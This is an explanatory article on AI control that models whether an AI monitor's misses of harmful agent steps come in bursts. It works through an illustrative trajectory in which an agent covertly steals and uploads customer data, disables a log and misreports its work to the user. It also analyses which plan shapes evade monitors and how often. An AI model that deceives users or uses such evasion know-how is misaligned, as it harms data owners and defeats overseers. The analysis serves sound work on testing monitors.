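# Do an AI monitor's misses come in bursts? Measuring clustered misses over long agent runs

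## What a monitor miss is, and when misses are clustered

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, so that it can carry out tasks. The agent takes in a request, decides on an action, executes it and responds (Prakash, 2026, *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*). A long task repeats this cycle many times. In Prakash's example, an agent that orders parts for a factory collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run indefinitely, sleeping most of the time and waking when an event arrives.

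People cannot read everything that such agents do, so developers give much of the reading to other AI systems. A monitor is a system, usually a language model, that reads some or all of an agent's record and flags harmful behaviour. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors inside AI companies that review transcripts after the fact and pass what they flag to human reviewers, who decide how to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic test a monitor by running it on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, and counting how many it flags.

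A count of this kind gives only an average, so it doesn't show whether the monitor's misses are spread out over a long task or come several in a row. That difference can determine whether anyone notices a harmful plan that takes several steps.

### A trajectory of twelve steps

A step is one action of an agent, such as a command or a tool call, together with its result. A trajectory is the full ordered record of an agent's steps on one task. Not all studies divide trajectories into steps this way, so their step counts may not be comparable. For example, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of how to find the decisive error in a failed task, lets a step contain the agent's reasoning, its action or the environment's response.

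Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a nightly backup is slow. The agent does the job but also steals a table of customer data along the way. The monitor gives a verdict on every step, but nobody acts on the verdicts until the agent has finished.

| Step | What the agent does | Harmful? | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the backup job's settings | No | No flag | Correct |
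| 2 | Lists the programs now running | No | No flag | Correct |
| 3 | Deletes a test file it made itself | No | Flag | False alarm |
| 4 | Searches other users' folders for a password | Yes | Flag | Hit |
| 5 | Runs the backup once and times it | No | No flag | Correct |
| 6 | Opens the customer database with that password | Yes | No flag | Miss |
| 7 | Copies the customer table to its work folder | Yes | No flag | Miss |
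| 8 | Reads the manual of the compression tool | No | No flag | Correct |
| 9 | Switches off the database's access log | Yes | No flag | Miss |
| 10 | Changes the compression setting | No | No flag | Correct |
| 11 | Uploads the table to an outside website | Yes | Flag | Hit |
| 12 | Reports to the user that the backup is faster | No | No flag | Correct |

A miss is a harmful step that the monitor read but did not flag, and a false alarm is a flag on harmless behaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a collection of test cases for AI monitors, defines the miss rate as FN / (TP + FN), where FN (false negatives) is the number of misses and TP (true positives) is the number of hits. The backup agent's monitor missed three of five harmful steps, a miss rate of 60%, and raised a false alarm on one of seven harmless steps, or 14%. The unit matters when comparing such figures, because *AutoMonitor-Bench*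 scores one verdict per whole solution or trajectory, whereas the 60% counts single steps.

Now drop the seven harmless steps and write H for a hit and M for a miss. The trajectory becomes a short row:

H M M M H

Statisticians call an unbroken series of identical outcomes a run, so this row contains a run of three misses, at steps 6, 7 and 9. Step 8 doesn't break the run because it was harmless and gave the monitor nothing to miss.

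Such a row exists only if the monitor keeps judging after its first flag. If this monitor had been able to halt the agent, its false alarm at step 3 would have ended the task, and there would be no row. Some training set-ups also stop at the first flag. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor by moving it through recorded trajectories, and ends the pass when the monitor's verdict is "ask" or "stop". That works for teaching a monitor when to intervene, but to study the order of misses, researchers have to let the monitor judge every harmful step of a recorded trajectory.

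### What the monitor gets to read

Developers can give a monitor a trajectory step by step, in chunks, or whole.

A step-by-step monitor usually gives one verdict per action and sees some of the history before it. The monitor of Gu and colleagues receives the task, the access policy, a limited view of earlier records and the agent's proposed action, and it answers before the action executes. A monitor of this type is already in wide use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while the system strips out the agent's own prose and the tool results. Some actions, including edits to files inside the user's project, never reach the monitor. If one of those edits did harm, the fault would be a gap in coverage rather than a miss, and it would need a different repair.

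A chunk is a block of consecutive steps that the monitor reads without the rest of the trajectory. If we split the backup trajectory into chunks of four steps, the monitor gives three verdicts, on steps 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory gives one verdict at the end. It can also read everything so far at repeated points as the trajectory grows, which is called incremental monitoring.

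A wider view would help a monitor because some steps are harmful only in combination with others. Copying a table to a work folder (step 7) looks like ordinary work unless the monitor knows where the password came from. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which followed trouble with a model built to work for very long periods, argues that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, attributes 17.5% of one group of the monitor's errors to risk that builds up over several steps.

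But how much of the trajectory the monitor reads at once also affects the sequence of hits and misses. If it reads steps 5–8 as one chunk and raises no flag, it misses steps 6 and 7 in a single judgment, so the chunking itself makes those two misses occur together. If it gives a single verdict on the whole trajectory, it catches or misses all five harmful steps together, unless it also identifies the steps it flags. Comparing runs of misses between a step-by-step monitor and a chunked one therefore makes little sense unless the comparison accounts for this grouping.

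Combining many small verdicts also makes false alarms more likely. Usually one flag anywhere counts as a flag on the whole, so the risk of a false alarm grows with length, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out for monitors that check written reasoning. Anthropic's monitor raises a false alarm on 0.4% of actions in real traffic. If false alarms are independent, a session with 100 checked actions, all harmless, has a 33% chance of at least one. The monitor's fast first stage, used alone, misses 6.6% of the real dangerous actions, compared with 17% for the full system, but it wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, at least one false alarm in 100 harmless actions is almost certain. So a developer can't simply make the monitor more sensitive until the misses disappear.

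### Independence

Misses are independent when knowing that the monitor missed one harmful step tells nothing about whether it will miss the next. In symbols,

P(miss on the next step | miss on this one) = P(miss on the next step),

and the same must hold for everything that came before, not just the latest verdict. A coin behaves like this. Misses are clustered when a miss makes further misses nearby more likely than the overall miss rate would suggest.

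Independent misses still form runs, and do so more often than people tend to expect. Three misses and two hits can occur in ten different orders, and the misses are all together in three of them (MMMHH, HMMMH and HHMMM). So if misses are independent, the misses in a row with three misses in five have a 30% chance of being consecutive. The backup trajectory is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor lost track of what was happening after step 4. A firm answer would require many more harmful steps.

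Ordinary error bars also assume that outcomes are independent, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 dangerous actions in real sessions, of which the monitor missed about nine, and a standard 95% interval for it runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If several of those actions came from the same session and the monitor tends to miss them together, the true uncertainty is wider than that interval.

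### Bursts, shared blind spots and drift

Three things can make misses cluster. Each of the four invented patterns below covers two trajectories with ten harmful steps each, and the monitor misses exactly half of the twenty steps. The miss rate is therefore the same for all four patterns and can't distinguish them.

| Pattern | First trajectory | Second trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | H M M H M H H M H M | M H H M M H M H M H |
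| Bursts | H H M M M M M H H H | H M M M H H H M M H |
| Shared blind spot | M M M M M M M M M M | H H H H H H H H H H |
| Drift | H H H M H H M M M M | H H M H H M H M M M |

A burst is a stretch of a trajectory in which misses are much more likely than usual. Anthropic's account of its monitor suggests how one might arise, though it doesn't report any. In most of the misses that its staff examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as permission. For instance, a user had said to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the monitor took this to cover overwriting the shared history. Because such a remark stays in the record, it could plausibly lead the monitor to excuse several actions in a row while the agent works on that pull request, and stop having an effect once the agent moves on. This is an inference, since Anthropic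 does not say in what order the misses occurred or how many came from one session.

A shared blind spot is a cause of misses that lasts for the whole trajectory. The misread remark would become one if it appeared in the user's opening request and seemed to permit everything after it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) provides a firmer example. Xu asked nine language models to judge from a single transcript whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. In some of the tests, leaking and clean transcripts had exactly the same distribution, so no reader of one transcript could beat chance, however capable, and all nine models performed at chance. A monitor at chance flags leaks no more often than clean transcripts, so one tuned to give few false alarms would miss nearly all the leaks. The models' accuracy was 50.4% when they were asked to imagine a second execution for comparison,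 and 90.0% when they were given a real one and a rule for comparing the two. They needed new information, which more steps of the same kind would not have supplied.

Drift is a slow rise in the miss rate as a session gets longer. The clearest measurement of it concerns human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. That is decent evidence that this monitor doesn't drift over sessions as long as the testers' sessions. The study can't show whether misses come in bursts, because each session contained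 only one dangerous command.

The patterns differ in what a miss lets one predict. When misses come in bursts, two harmful steps tend to share an outcome only if they are close together. With a shared blind spot, a miss on the first step raises the chance of a miss on the tenth as much as on the second. Under drift, by contrast, misses can be fully independent once one knows the position of each step. Late misses are next to each other only because there are more of them late, so a count of runs that ignores position will still show clustering. Real monitors may well show a mixture, such as a miss rate that rises slowly with occasional bursts.

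### Why plans of several steps raise the question

If an agent can do its damage with one command, such as one that deletes a live database, the monitor has only one chance to flag it. The miss rate is then the probability that the harm goes unflagged, and the order of misses doesn't affect it.

A plan of several harmful steps gives the monitor several chances to catch it, and one flag may be enough. The relevant measure is therefore the escape rate, the share of harmful plans in which the monitor misses every harmful step. All the rows above have a 50% miss rate, but a full ten-step plan escapes only under the shared blind spot, where one of the two plans does. Shorter plans can escape more easily. Four consecutive harmful steps could go unflagged within the five-miss burst or at the end of the first drifting row, but not in the independent rows, neither of which has more than two consecutive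 misses.

The effect of a single flag depends on the response it triggers. At OpenAI, a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because one hit can stop the activity under that rule, clustered misses are the main concern. In Claude Code, a flag blocks one action and the agent looks for another way. Only three blocks in a row or twenty in total stop the agent and bring in a human, so clustering can help. Both burst rows contain three hits in a row and neither independent row does, so only the bursty monitor would trigger the stop, provided no permitted action falls between those hits.

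Whether a hit can prevent harm also depends on when it comes. Gu and colleagues mark in each harmful trajectory the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. For the backup agent this is step 11, the upload. A monitor that judges actions before they execute can still block the upload, but one that reviews transcripts afterwards cannot. If the transcript monitor's misses had begun at step 4 instead of step 6, its only hit would have come after the upload, and the escape rate would still count that plan as caught.

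## How clustering changes the chance of catching a harmful plan

Imagine a monitor that misses 26% of harmful steps, and a plan with ten harmful steps that any single flag would stop. The plan escapes only if the monitor misses all ten. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of that is a product of ten factors:

escape rate = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

Here q₁ is the chance of a miss on the first harmful step. Each later factor is the chance of a miss on that step, given that the monitor missed every earlier harmful step. The product is exact for any pattern of misses. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to calculate how often an agent gets every step of a task right, and warn against replacing the conditional factors with each step's average rate.

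That replacement gives the right escape rate only in special cases, mainly when misses are independent. All ten factors are then 0.26, and the escape rate is 0.26¹⁰, or about 1.4 in a million. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the equivalent formula for agents "only a baseline", because dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower.

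With two harmful steps, one extra number is enough to correct the baseline. Write m for the miss rate and ρ for the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always agree. Then

P(both missed) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

For m = 0.26, the chance of missing both steps is 6.8% when ρ is 0, 16.4% when it is 0.5 and 26% when it is 1. Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with two steps whose success depends on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the rates gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed. The actual chance is one half if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

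When a plan takes more than two steps, the pairwise correlations between misses are not enough to calculate the chance of catching it. The calculation also requires a model of why the misses cluster, since a shared blind spot and a burst lead to different formulas.

### A miss rate that differs between trajectories

A model of a shared blind spot gives each trajectory its own fixed miss rate and treats the misses within it as independent. The escape rate for plans with ten harmful steps is then the average of (miss rate)¹⁰ over all trajectories, which can be far larger than the tenth power of the average miss rate. For example, if the monitor misses everything in 15% of trajectories and 13% of harmful steps in the rest, its average miss rate is still 26%, but about 15% of these plans escape, and adding more steps would not lower that rate below 15%.

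A less extreme version lets the miss rate vary smoothly between trajectories. Statisticians usually describe this variation with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The number of misses per trajectory then follows the beta-binomial model. The average miss rate is α / (α + β), and the correlation between misses at any two harmful steps in the same trajectory is 1 / (α + β + 1). An average of 0.26 with a correlation of 0.5 requires α = 0.26 and β = 0.74. With those values, most trajectories have a miss rate close to 0 or 1.

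The escape rate for n harmful steps is

α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+n−1)/(α+β+n−1),

which for ten steps becomes

0.26/1 × 1.26/2 × 2.26/3 × … × 9.26/10 = 0.052.

So about 5.2% of plans escape. The terms of this product are the q's of the chain rule, which rise from 26% to 63%, then 75%, and reach 93% at the tenth step. Each miss is evidence that this is one of the trajectories in which the monitor catches little, so the next miss is more likely. Each later step therefore adds less protection than the one before. A plan of twenty harmful steps escapes 3.1% of the time under this model, compared with about 2 in a trillion under independence.

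The same averaging appears in research on language models that get many tries at a problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found on 128 mathematics problems that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, while the average over all the problems falls only as a power law. They proved that this slower decline appears when enough problems have a success rate very close to zero. If each harmful step counts as a try and each flag as a success, their result for the beta distribution implies that the escape rate falls roughly as n to the power −0.74, so doubling the length of the plan removes only about 40% of the escapes.

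This also means that a measured correlation of 0.5 doesn't pin the escape rate down. What matters for a long plan is how many trajectories have a catch rate near zero, and two monitors with equal correlations can differ in that. The monitor that is blind in 15% of trajectories and misses 13% elsewhere has a correlation of exactly 0.5. So does one that misses 80% of harmful steps in a quarter of trajectories and about 8% in the others. All of these have a miss rate of 26%:

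| Distribution of miss rates (correlation 0.5) | Ten harmful steps | Twenty harmful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Some trajectories at 100%, the rest at 13% | 15% escape | 15% escape |
| Beta distribution | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| Some trajectories at 80%, the rest at 8% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The 5.2% thus reasonably illustrates how much a strong shared blind spot weakens monitoring, but nobody could predict it from the miss rate and the correlation alone.

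### Bursts and the Gilbert–Elliott model

The standard model of bursts comes from telephone engineering. Clicks and crashes on a line damage several digits close together, which a model with independent errors can't reproduce. Gilbert (1960), in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*, proposed a line with two hidden states. In the good state every digit arrives intact, and in the bad state a coin toss decides whether each digit is wrong. E. O. Elliott's *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels* (1963) addressed how to predict the performance of error-correcting codes on such lines. Elliott also generalised Gilbert's model to allow errors in the good state, though less often than in the bad one. *Burst Error Channels*, an LNTwww tutorial from the Technical University of Munich, gives the formulas for this version, now called the Gilbert–Elliott model.

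To apply the model to a monitor, replace "wrong digit" with "miss". Four numbers then describe the monitor, and the values here are invented for illustration:

- from one step to the next, the monitor passes from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.02;
- it passes from the bad state back to the good one with probability 0.08;
- in the good state it misses a harmful step with probability 0.1;
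- in the bad state it misses one with probability 0.9.

The state can change at any step, harmful or harmless. A stay in the bad state lasts 1/0.08 = 12.5 steps on average, and a stay in the good state lasts 1/0.02 = 50. In the long run the monitor spends 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20% of its time in the bad state, so its average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, as before. Nobody can observe the state directly. Gilbert noted that even a long record of errors doesn't reveal it, because the bad state also produces correct digits. Similarly, a monitor in the bad state still catches some harmful steps, so a hit doesn't show that it is in the good state.

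The escape rate takes some bookkeeping but no advanced mathematics. After each harmful step, keep two numbers. Let g be the probability that the monitor has missed everything so far and is now in the good state, and b the same for the bad state. For the first harmful step,

g = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
b = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

and together they make 0.26. Before the second step the state may change, and then the monitor gives its verdict. There are two ways to be in the good state at step 2 (staying there or arriving from the bad state), and likewise two ways to be in the bad one:

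g = (0.08 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.08) × 0.1 = 0.0093
b = (0.08 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.92) × 0.9 = 0.1505

The sum is 0.160, so 16% of two-step plans escape. Feeding these two numbers into the same pair of equations gives step 3:

g = (0.0093 × 0.98 + 0.1505 × 0.08) × 0.1 = 0.0021
b = (0.0093 × 0.02 + 0.1505 × 0.92) × 0.9 = 0.1248

The chance that the monitor misses every step is 0.127 after three steps. From the fourth step to the tenth, it falls to 0.105, 0.087, 0.072, 0.059, 0.049, 0.041 and 0.034. A plan of ten consecutive harmful steps therefore escapes about 3.4% of the time, roughly 24,000 times as often as it would if misses were independent.

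Almost all of the chance of escape comes from plans that start in a bad stretch, stay in it throughout and are missed at every step. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.9 × (0.92 × 0.9)⁹, or 3.3%. A plan that starts in a bad stretch escapes 17% of the time, compared with 0.05% for one that starts in a good stretch. The calculation assumes that harmful plans coincide with bad stretches only by chance. If something connected with the plan causes the bad stretch, such as a remark that the monitor misreads as permission, 17% is the better estimate of the chance of escape.

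The result also depends heavily on how long the bad stretches last. If the monitor is in the bad state 20% of the time and the two miss rates stay the same, 0.09% of ten-step plans escape when bad stretches average 2.5 steps, and 6.5% escape when they average 125 steps. If the state never changes during a trajectory, 7.0% escape, and the bad state is a shared blind spot that affects a fifth of all trajectories from start to finish.

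| Consecutive harmful steps | Independent | Bursts | Shared blind spot (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 0.00014% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 2 in a trillion | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.002% | 1.6% |

The two clustered models give nearly the same answers for plans of up to about five steps, because the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.48 in one and 0.5 in the other. They diverge for longer plans. A bad stretch always has an 8% chance of ending at the next step, so each additional harmful step eventually multiplies the escape rate by about 0.83. A shared blind spot doesn't end, so the corresponding factor rises towards 1. A developer testing plans of five harmful steps would learn that misses are clustered, but very little about what kind of clustering.

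Drift, an upward trend in the miss rate over the session, fits neither model. If drift is the only cause of clustering, a plan's escape rate is the product of the miss rates at its ten steps. Because those rates are unequal, their product is smaller than it would be if every step had the average rate, so a plan spread over the whole session would escape slightly less often than 1.4 times in a million. A ten-step plan that falls late in the session is more likely to escape, about 270 times in a million if the miss rate has risen to 44% by then.

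### How far to trust the model

Gilbert's model assumes that bad stretches begin and end at random. He thought it reasonable that they begin at random, since unrelated clicks and crashes would do so, but wrote that only mathematical simplicity justified assuming that they end that way. A monitor's bad stretches might well behave differently. If some last three steps and others several hundred, the escape rate for long plans will be higher than a model with one typical length predicts.

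Even on telephone lines, the model was not always needed. Gilbert compared it with data from two of the noisiest circuits in a large measurement programme. On a local circuit, independent errors at a constant rate of about 0.5% fitted the data well. On the other, a long-distance line of more than 500 miles, errors came in bursts, and his fit implies that bad stretches averaged about 29 digits. Engineers have since found the model adequate in other settings. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld, in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, fitted it to records of lost internet packets and concluded that simple models of this type capture the pattern of losses.

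For AI systems, the nearest measurements concern agents' errors in their own work, not a monitor's misses. Wang and colleagues collect several. When the coding agent SWE-agent used GPT-4, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. In repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark called Toolathlon, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous call had. A model's later accuracy also fell when experimenters planted false earlier outputs in its history, which is better evidence that errors cause further errors. The SWE-agent figures are harder to interpret because they may not reflect bursts. A difficult task, like a blind spot, is a shared cause that can produce many errors without any one of them causing the next.

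Lin and colleagues measured the dependence directly. In ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, both models they tested were more likely to succeed on a step if they had succeeded on all the steps before it. Multiplying average success rates therefore underestimated the chance of a flawless start to the game at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of questions with no environment to act in, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and the interval around it barely excluded zero.

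An agent builds on its own mistakes because its earlier outputs and their effects become part of its later input. A monitor that reads its own past verdicts, or a long shared history, may also build on its mistakes, while one that judges each step from scratch has less opportunity to. These findings therefore make clustered misses plausible for some monitors, but they don't provide values for any of the four parameters. Those values would have to be estimated from the monitor's own verdicts, using methods that belong with the tests for runs.

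### Averages that look almost the same

A developer who looks only at averages would hardly notice the effect of clustering. Suppose a harmful plan continues until the monitor flags it. If misses are independent, the first flag comes at harmful step 1.35 on average (1 divided by 0.74). Under the burst model, it comes at about step 2.15, less than one step later. But the share of plans that get through ten steps without a flag is 24,000 times as large under the burst model.

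This is because the average position of the first flag equals 1 plus the sum of the escape rates for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The ten-step escape rate adds only 0.034 to that sum. The first few terms dominate it, and they describe plans that the monitor catches early anyway. Other common summaries are even less informative. Under independence, bursts and the shared blind spot alike, the monitor flags 74% of plans at the first harmful step and raises an average of 7.4 flags per ten harmful steps.

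A developer who measures "time to detection" can easily leave out the escaped plans, and this can rank monitors in the wrong order. Among ten-step plans that the monitor catches, the average first flag comes at step 1.35 under independence, 1.68 under bursts and 1.56 under the shared blind spot. The blind spot therefore looks better than the bursts, although it lets more plans through. If the developer instead lets plans go on indefinitely, the average for the blind spot is infinite, because the escape rate falls too slowly for the sum to converge. In a real test, the average would depend mostly on a few trajectories with no flag and on when the developer stopped waiting.

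### Harmful steps that lie further apart

So far the ten harmful steps came directly one after another. If harmless steps lie between them, the monitor has time to leave the bad state. In the Gilbert–Elliott model, the correlation between the hidden state now and the hidden state k steps later is

(1 − 0.02 − 0.08)ᵏ = 0.9ᵏ.

*Guessing Random Additive Noise Decoding of Network Coded Data* (2022) calls the quantity in brackets the channel's "memory", and *Keep the bursts and ditch the interleavers* (2020) calls it the channel's "correlation". When it is 0, errors are independent. When it is 0.9, the correlation between the monitor's current and later states falls to 0.59 after five steps, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. If the monitor is in the bad state now, the chance that it will be in the bad state twenty steps later is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or 30%, which is not far above the long-run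 20%.

The recursion works as before, except that one uses the chances of a change of state over k steps instead of one. For ten harmful steps the results are:

| Distance between harmful steps | Escape rate, bursts | Escape rate, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| 5 steps | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 steps | 0.016% | 5.2% |
| 20 steps | 0.0008% | 5.2% |

At a distance of twenty steps, about 8 plans in a million escape. That is five to six times the rate expected if misses were independent, but far below the rate at short distances. If the misses come from a shared blind spot, distance has no effect. Comparing escape rates at different distances can therefore distinguish clustering from a shared blind spot, and test data can be designed to allow this comparison.

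It would be unwise to count on harmful steps being this far apart. Ten harmful steps spaced twenty apart span 181 steps, and many harmful plans are more compact because one action prepares the next. The backup agent described earlier took its five harmful steps at positions 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. Under the burst model, the monitor would miss this whole plan 6.9% of the time. That is only slightly below the 8.7% for five harmful steps in a row, and nearly 60 times the rate if misses were independent.

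### When one flag is not enough

A developer may require several flags so that a single false alarm doesn't trigger a response. Clustering can then raise the chance of catching a harmful plan, as it can with the stop rule in Claude Code.

Clustering can help a weak monitor catch harmful plans when a response requires several flags. For example, a monitor that misses 80% of harmful steps, close to the rate for human testers early in a session in Anthropic's study, flags an average of two steps out of ten. If a response requires five flags, this monitor catches 3.3% of plans when its misses are independent. If its outcomes are completely dependent, it flags either all ten steps or none, and it catches 20%. Partial dependence can produce most of that gain, since the monitor catches 19% in the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5.

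Clustering makes plans with no flags and plans with many flags more common, but it doesn't change the average number of flags per plan. If the rule requires more flags than that average, the extra plans with many flags raise the share of plans caught. If it requires fewer, the extra plans with few or no flags lower that share. At the original miss rate of 26%, the average is 7.4 flags, so clustering makes the same five-flag rule less effective. It catches 97.6% of plans when misses are independent and only 74% when they are completely dependent.

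Elliott's 1963 paper proposed a convenient table for such calculations, which lists P(m, n), the probability of m errors in a block of n digits. For a monitor, misses take the place of errors. P(10, 10) is then the escape rate when one flag is enough, and the escape rate when five flags are required is the sum from P(6, 10) to P(10, 10). A developer who has estimated the whole table can evaluate any rule that depends on the number of flags, without deciding which model of clustering is right.

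But if false alarms cluster too, the gain for weak monitors comes with a higher chance that harmless runs reach the five-flag threshold. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless steps. If false alarms are independent, ten harmless steps produce five or more flags only about 0.08% of the time. If they are completely dependent, the figure is 8.5%, so requiring five flags no longer filters out any false alarms. A remark that makes one harmless action look suspicious could easily do the same for the next several, so it would be odd to assume that misses cluster but false alarms are independent.

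### What coding theory does about bursts

Engineers who send data over noisy lines add redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. In the simplest scheme, the sender transmits each digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote gives the wrong digit only if at least two of the three copies are wrong. If 5% of digits arrive wrong and the errors are independent, this happens about 0.7% of the time. If the errors come in bursts that always cover a whole group of three, it happens 5% of the time, the same error rate as sending each digit once.

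More efficient codes have the same problem. A designer chooses how many errors per block the code can repair, and when errors are scattered, almost every block has close to the average number. Bursts leave most blocks with no errors and a few with more than the code can repair, and the unused capacity in the clean blocks can't help the damaged ones. A plan that falls inside a bad stretch is like one of those damaged blocks, because the monitor's good performance elsewhere doesn't help catch it.

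Interleaving is the classic remedy. Suppose four digits, A, B, C and D, each go out three times. In the obvious order, the line carries

A A A B B B C C C D D D

and a burst that destroys the first four places wipes out every copy of A. The sender can instead transmit one copy of each digit in turn:

A B C D A B C D A B C D

Now a burst of four errors destroys exactly one copy of each digit, wherever it begins, and the majority vote repairs every digit. The line still makes the same number of errors, but they are spread across the groups so that each group has few enough for the code to correct.

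Gilbert described the same idea for a line that several senders share. If N senders take turns sending one digit at a time, neighbouring digits in a message are N places apart on the line, and their errors are nearly independent when N is large enough. The table of distances above applies the same reasoning to harmful steps. A developer can't reorder an agent's actions, but can choose which steps the monitor reads together and how often it reads them. Some changes to monitors make use of these choices.

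Interleaving has two drawbacks that matter for monitors too. The first is delay, because the receiver has to wait for the last copy before it can take the vote. A monitor can wait if it reviews finished transcripts, but usually not if it must answer before an action executes. The second is that interleaving discards information. Gilbert pointed out that, for a given error rate, a line with independent errors has the lowest capacity, so a bursty line can in principle carry more data if the code exploits the clustering of errors. Exploiting clustering is less promising for monitoring, because a receiver can use the redundancy in a coded message to detect errors, whereas a missed step looks exactly like a harmless one in the monitor's output.

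Interleaving helps only if the burst is shorter than the whole transmission. If the line is bad from the first digit to the last, every group is full of errors, whatever order the digits are sent in. A shared blind spot is the equivalent for a monitor, because rearranging or repeating the same reading does not change the 5.2%.

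## Choosing test data that can show clustering

The calculations so far assumed that the miss rate and the correlation were known. A developer has to estimate both from rows of hits and misses like the backup agent's, and most published test sets for monitors can't produce such rows.

### What the data must contain

Suitable test data have several harmful steps in each trajectory, each labeled and with its position recorded. The developer also needs the monitor's verdicts on each harmful step from several runs on the same input.

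If each trajectory has only one harmful step, the developer has no pairs of outcomes to compare and can't estimate the correlation, however many trajectories they collect. With two harmful steps per trajectory, they can estimate the correlation but can't observe a run of misses longer than two. Bursts and shared blind spots predict nearly the same escape rates for plans of up to about five steps, so the developer needs at least some trajectories with ten or more harmful steps to tell them apart.

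If the labels leave out harmful steps, the monitor's misses on those steps aren't counted. Labels that mark harmless steps as harmful turn correct verdicts into misses. If one "harmful" label in ten is wrong in this way, a monitor that really misses 26% appears to miss 33%, and wrong labels next to each other create a false run of misses. The worst labeller has the same weaknesses as the monitor, because it omits the steps that the monitor misses. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared an AI judge with a simple statistical monitor. The judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted content had reached the agent. The statistical monitor caught all of those corruption cases. Labels from the judge would have left out most of them.

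A test that stops at the monitor's first flag still gives estimates of the q's in the chain rule, but few trajectories remain for the later ones. At a miss rate of 26%, only about 26 trajectories in 100 reach a second harmful step without a flag.

The developer needs the positions to tell drift from bursts and to compare harmful steps at different distances.

Running the monitor several times on each transcript matters because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text. A monitor with a miss rate of 26% may miss the same quarter of harmful steps every time, or it may miss every harmful step in about a quarter of runs. Rerunning it on the same transcript helps catch missed steps only if the misses change between runs. A burst that recurs at the same steps suggests a cause in the transcript, such as a remark the monitor misreads, while a burst that moves between runs suggests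 a cause in the monitor's run, such as its earlier verdicts.

### What existing test sets offer

*AutoMonitor-Bench*, from January 2026, measures average miss rates over a wide range of tasks. This helps in choosing a monitor but can't show whether misses cluster within a run, because each sample gets a single verdict and the benchmark doesn't locate the misbehaviour within it. It pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with benign responses to the same tasks, for 3,010 samples in question answering, coding and reasoning. The misbehaviour consists of safety and permission violations, answers swayed by a misleading cue, and exploitation of loopholes in how a task is scored. Across 22 models used as monitors, miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Asking GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence, for instance,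 cut its miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations and 33% of the cue-driven answers.

*ATBench* (2026) uses full agent trajectories but has no step-level labels either. It labels each whole trajectory safe or unsafe and describes the type of risk in the unsafe ones. *RePolicy* (2026) reports that ATBench has 1,000 trajectories, half of them unsafe, with about nine turns on average. *AgentDoG* (2026), which uses an earlier version with 500 trajectories, counts a trajectory as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe action. A monitor that detects one harmful step out of six therefore gets the same credit as one that detects all six.

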